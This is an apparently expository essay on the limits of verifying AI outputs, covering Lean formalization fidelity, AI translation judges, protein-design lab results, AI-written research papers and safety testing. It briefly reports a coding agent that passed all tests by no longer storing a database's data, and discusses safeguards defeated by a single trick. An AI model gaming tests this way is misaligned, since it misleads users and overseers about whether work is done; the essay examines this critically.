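Even if the statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean's check confirmed the theorem but not the written proof.

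Bastounis and colleagues also found differences between the written proof and the Lean proof in a much larger case, OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean results need m + 5 because they use a different series. For another bound, the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different method. These differences do not weaken the theorem, since the Lean proof does not rely on the paper's versions of these results. But Lean has not checked the stronger lemma, so a mathematician who wants to use it elsewhere has to check the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not say the argument is wrong.

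A proof that departs from the published one can also improve on it. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where its proof had to depart from the published record, the most serious in the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) reports in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, avoids the problem by another route.

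### Can anyone guarantee a faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no AI system can guarantee faithful translations of arbitrary mathematical text. For example, a textbook might define n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, then set r = 1/(n + 1) and remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is trivial if n exists, but if n doesn't exist, r has no meaning and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the sentence.

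The equation a + b = n has a solution for every n, namely a = n and b = 0, so there is no smallest n without one. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function silently sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the theorem. Deciding in general whether some n has no solution is harder than the halting problem, so no program can always determine when to refuse. Bastounis and colleagues extend the construction to problems that are harder still.

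Once experts have confirmed that a formal statement is the intended one, the paper's proof does not need to be translated, because any proof that the kernel accepts will do. Bastounis and colleagues accept this, writing that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but they object to the written argument. In *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026), mathematicians with Lean experience wrote and audited 341 target statements and left the proofs to AI agents.

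Someone still has to translate the statement, but a result about all possible texts doesn't prevent a person from checking one sentence. Software can also decline doubtful cases. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a system that reports failure when its source is too ambiguous to translate. A separate agent checks the translations against a list of common errors, such as moving part of a theorem's conclusion into its assumptions.

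The reply is weaker for a library or a textbook, where readers want every definition and lemma to be right. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who examined one book for which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements and could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Meta had relied mostly on other AI models to check whether the translations were faithful.

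### AI judges of translations

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) counts a translation into Lean as faithful if it compiles and two AI judges from different model families approve it. In a random sample, this test agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 91.5% of cases and rarely accepted an unfaithful translation. One agent's translations compiled 29.5 percentage points more often than they passed the test, and human reviewers confirmed that real translation errors accounted for 23.8 of those points. For two other models, however, a further review found real errors in only 4 of 54 rejections. As translators improve, a larger share of rejections comes from the judges' mistakes.

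Software has an extra source of error because an AI model may prove things about its own formal description of a program rather than about the program itself. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification services, cite a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a program that stores data across several computers. Claude essentially returned the published description of the algorithm behind Etcd, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real program. In another study they cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

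Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code with ordinary software that follows a formal definition of the programming language. An easier but weaker precaution is to run the program and its description on the same inputs and compare the results, as Serbanuta and colleagues did for VeriContest.

### Proteins that have to bind

No proof can show that a newly designed protein sticks to its target. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory tests of proteins designed with GPT-6 models. The model designed the shapes of the small new proteins, and specialized software then supplied their amino-acid sequences and selected candidates. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results:

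| Designs | Number tested | Number that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Small new proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| Six nanobodies (small antibodies) with redesigned binding loops | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Redesigned pieces of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The redesigned proteins probably did better because they started from antibodies that already worked. For comparison, the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program, reported a 19% success rate, though in a different experiment.

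A program can certify some facts about a protein design, such as whether its predicted shape fits the target without overlapping it. But the real molecule may fold differently from the prediction. In a computer-only test of shape design, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. This does not show that more of the model's designs would work in a laboratory. In an account of an earlier protein model, OpenAI acknowledged that computer-only evaluations of protein design are often of limited value.

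The experiment takes the checker's place and, much like a checker, can be useful even when the producer is unreliable. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tested 20 would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. But testing is much slower and more expensive than running a checker, and the result covers only the proteins and conditions tested, so a protein that binds its target in a test tube may still fail as a medicine.

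OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes an automated laboratory that cut the cost of producing proteins by 40%, using an AI model that proposed experiments and learned from the results. It also notes that people can often evaluate ideas in mathematics and physics without physical experiments, whereas progress in biology depends on them.

Proofs about machines have the same limit. The Lyapunov function for the weight on a spring proves that the weight will come to rest if it follows the equations, but only measurements can show that a particular spring obeys those equations.

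### Research with no agreed test of quality

A program can check an essay's length and whether its quotations match their sources, but not whether the essay is good, because people don't share a definition of a good essay. The same is true of advice and of most research outside mathematics.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied this problem with two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an AI agent each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 worth of model usage and processors for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version from 1 to 6. The two versions received a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

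Many of the parts that a program could check were satisfactory. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, fixed problems with their equipment and supplied code to reproduce every result, though both failed one easy check because their papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine. The reviewers objected to things that no program could have confirmed, such as poorly motivated experiments and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. For example, one agent tried a few signals inside a model without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

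Expert review is the usual substitute for a certificate, but it is not very reliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. Authors who have spent months on a question should be better judges than ordinary reviewers, but the authors who judged the AI-written papers knew that an AI had written them and may have favored their own approach.

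AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts but mixed them in with minor complaints, so the agents gave the serious faults too little weight. The agents' built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance, while an outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts. Both final papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate, and the study can't show whether AI reviewers recognize good work.

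*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five papers in which an agent chose its own research questions. AI reviewers rated the papers favorable or borderline for a workshop, but nobody had compared those ratings with human decisions.

Kirgis and colleagues tested only two questions, mainly with Claude Opus 4.8. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, and the team plans to test newer models. Better models may write better papers, but people would still disagree about which papers are good.

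### Ruling out every kind of harm

Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The new version passed all the tests. Once someone notices such a failure, they can require the database to return whatever users have stored, and a checker can certify that property. But the database might also send copies of the data to a stranger, or reveal a password through small differences in its response times. Each of these failures needs its own requirement, and nobody can know that the set of requirements is complete.

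A checker can certify that a program never writes outside its own memory or never contacts the network, but not that it is harmless in every respect, because harmlessness has no complete definition. This problem is separate from undecidability, which can make even a single well-defined property hard to verify.

Harm is even harder to define for a language model, because it depends on who receives the answer and what they do with it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers biological misuse. With OpenAI's filters for hazardous requests switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any previously tested model on three of four knowledge benchmarks. It also excelled at practical tasks, including protein design. Protein design could also help someone develop a medicine, so a rule against it would not separate harmful uses from useful ones.

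An answer containing dangerous instructions proves that a model can supply them, but a test that produces no such answer tells the tester only about the prompts tried so far.

OpenAI relies on several layers of protection for GPT-5.6, according to its safety documentation. It argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so safeguards can still prevent it after an attacker completes one of them. Other systems look for suspicious patterns across conversations, and testing continues after release. Layers can reduce risk considerably. If two safeguards each missed one attack in ten and their failures were independent, only one attack in a hundred would pass both. But the failures aren't independent if a single trick can defeat both safeguards, and tests may not reveal that such a trick exists.

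### How much could become certifiable?

Optimists can point to outputs that were impractical to certify until recently. Lorica describes lean-zip, a compression program with a Lean proof that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original. AI agents repeatedly rewrote the program to make it faster, and could keep a change only if the proof still worked. In one test it compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust version, although other libraries were faster. Lorica expects engineers to spend less time reviewing code and more time deciding which properties matter.

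Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains how researchers can now use AI to verify their own papers. Buzzard, introducing the post, doubts that this would have seemed believable in 2024. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, give basic prompts for formalizing papers of up to 150 pages that depend on nothing outside Mathlib. They also tell mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements, because a certificate does not show that a statement means what its author thinks it means.

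Tolmach and Klaus think that easier proofs have moved the bottleneck to choosing specifications and assumptions. Before a prover can start work on a queue shared by several threads, for example, someone has to decide whether items must leave in order, whether memory can run out and which operations other threads can interrupt. Benjamin Friedman, the mathematician who wrote the essay Proofs and Prompts, believes results that Lean has verified, but he considers this an appeal to authority and wants mathematicians to convince themselves by studying the proof.

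The optimists have the better argument where a short specification covers what users need, as with compression, and AI has made proofs practical in many more of these cases. Easier proofs help much less with research quality or general harmlessness, because these lack a specification. People may be able to separate out more checkable parts, such as the calculations in a scientific paper, and leave less to judgment.

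An automatic judge could assess some of these remaining outputs if its error rate were low enough. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable judge of AI research could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning, which gives developers a strong reason to build one. But like the trained checkers described earlier, it would not be guaranteed to be sound.
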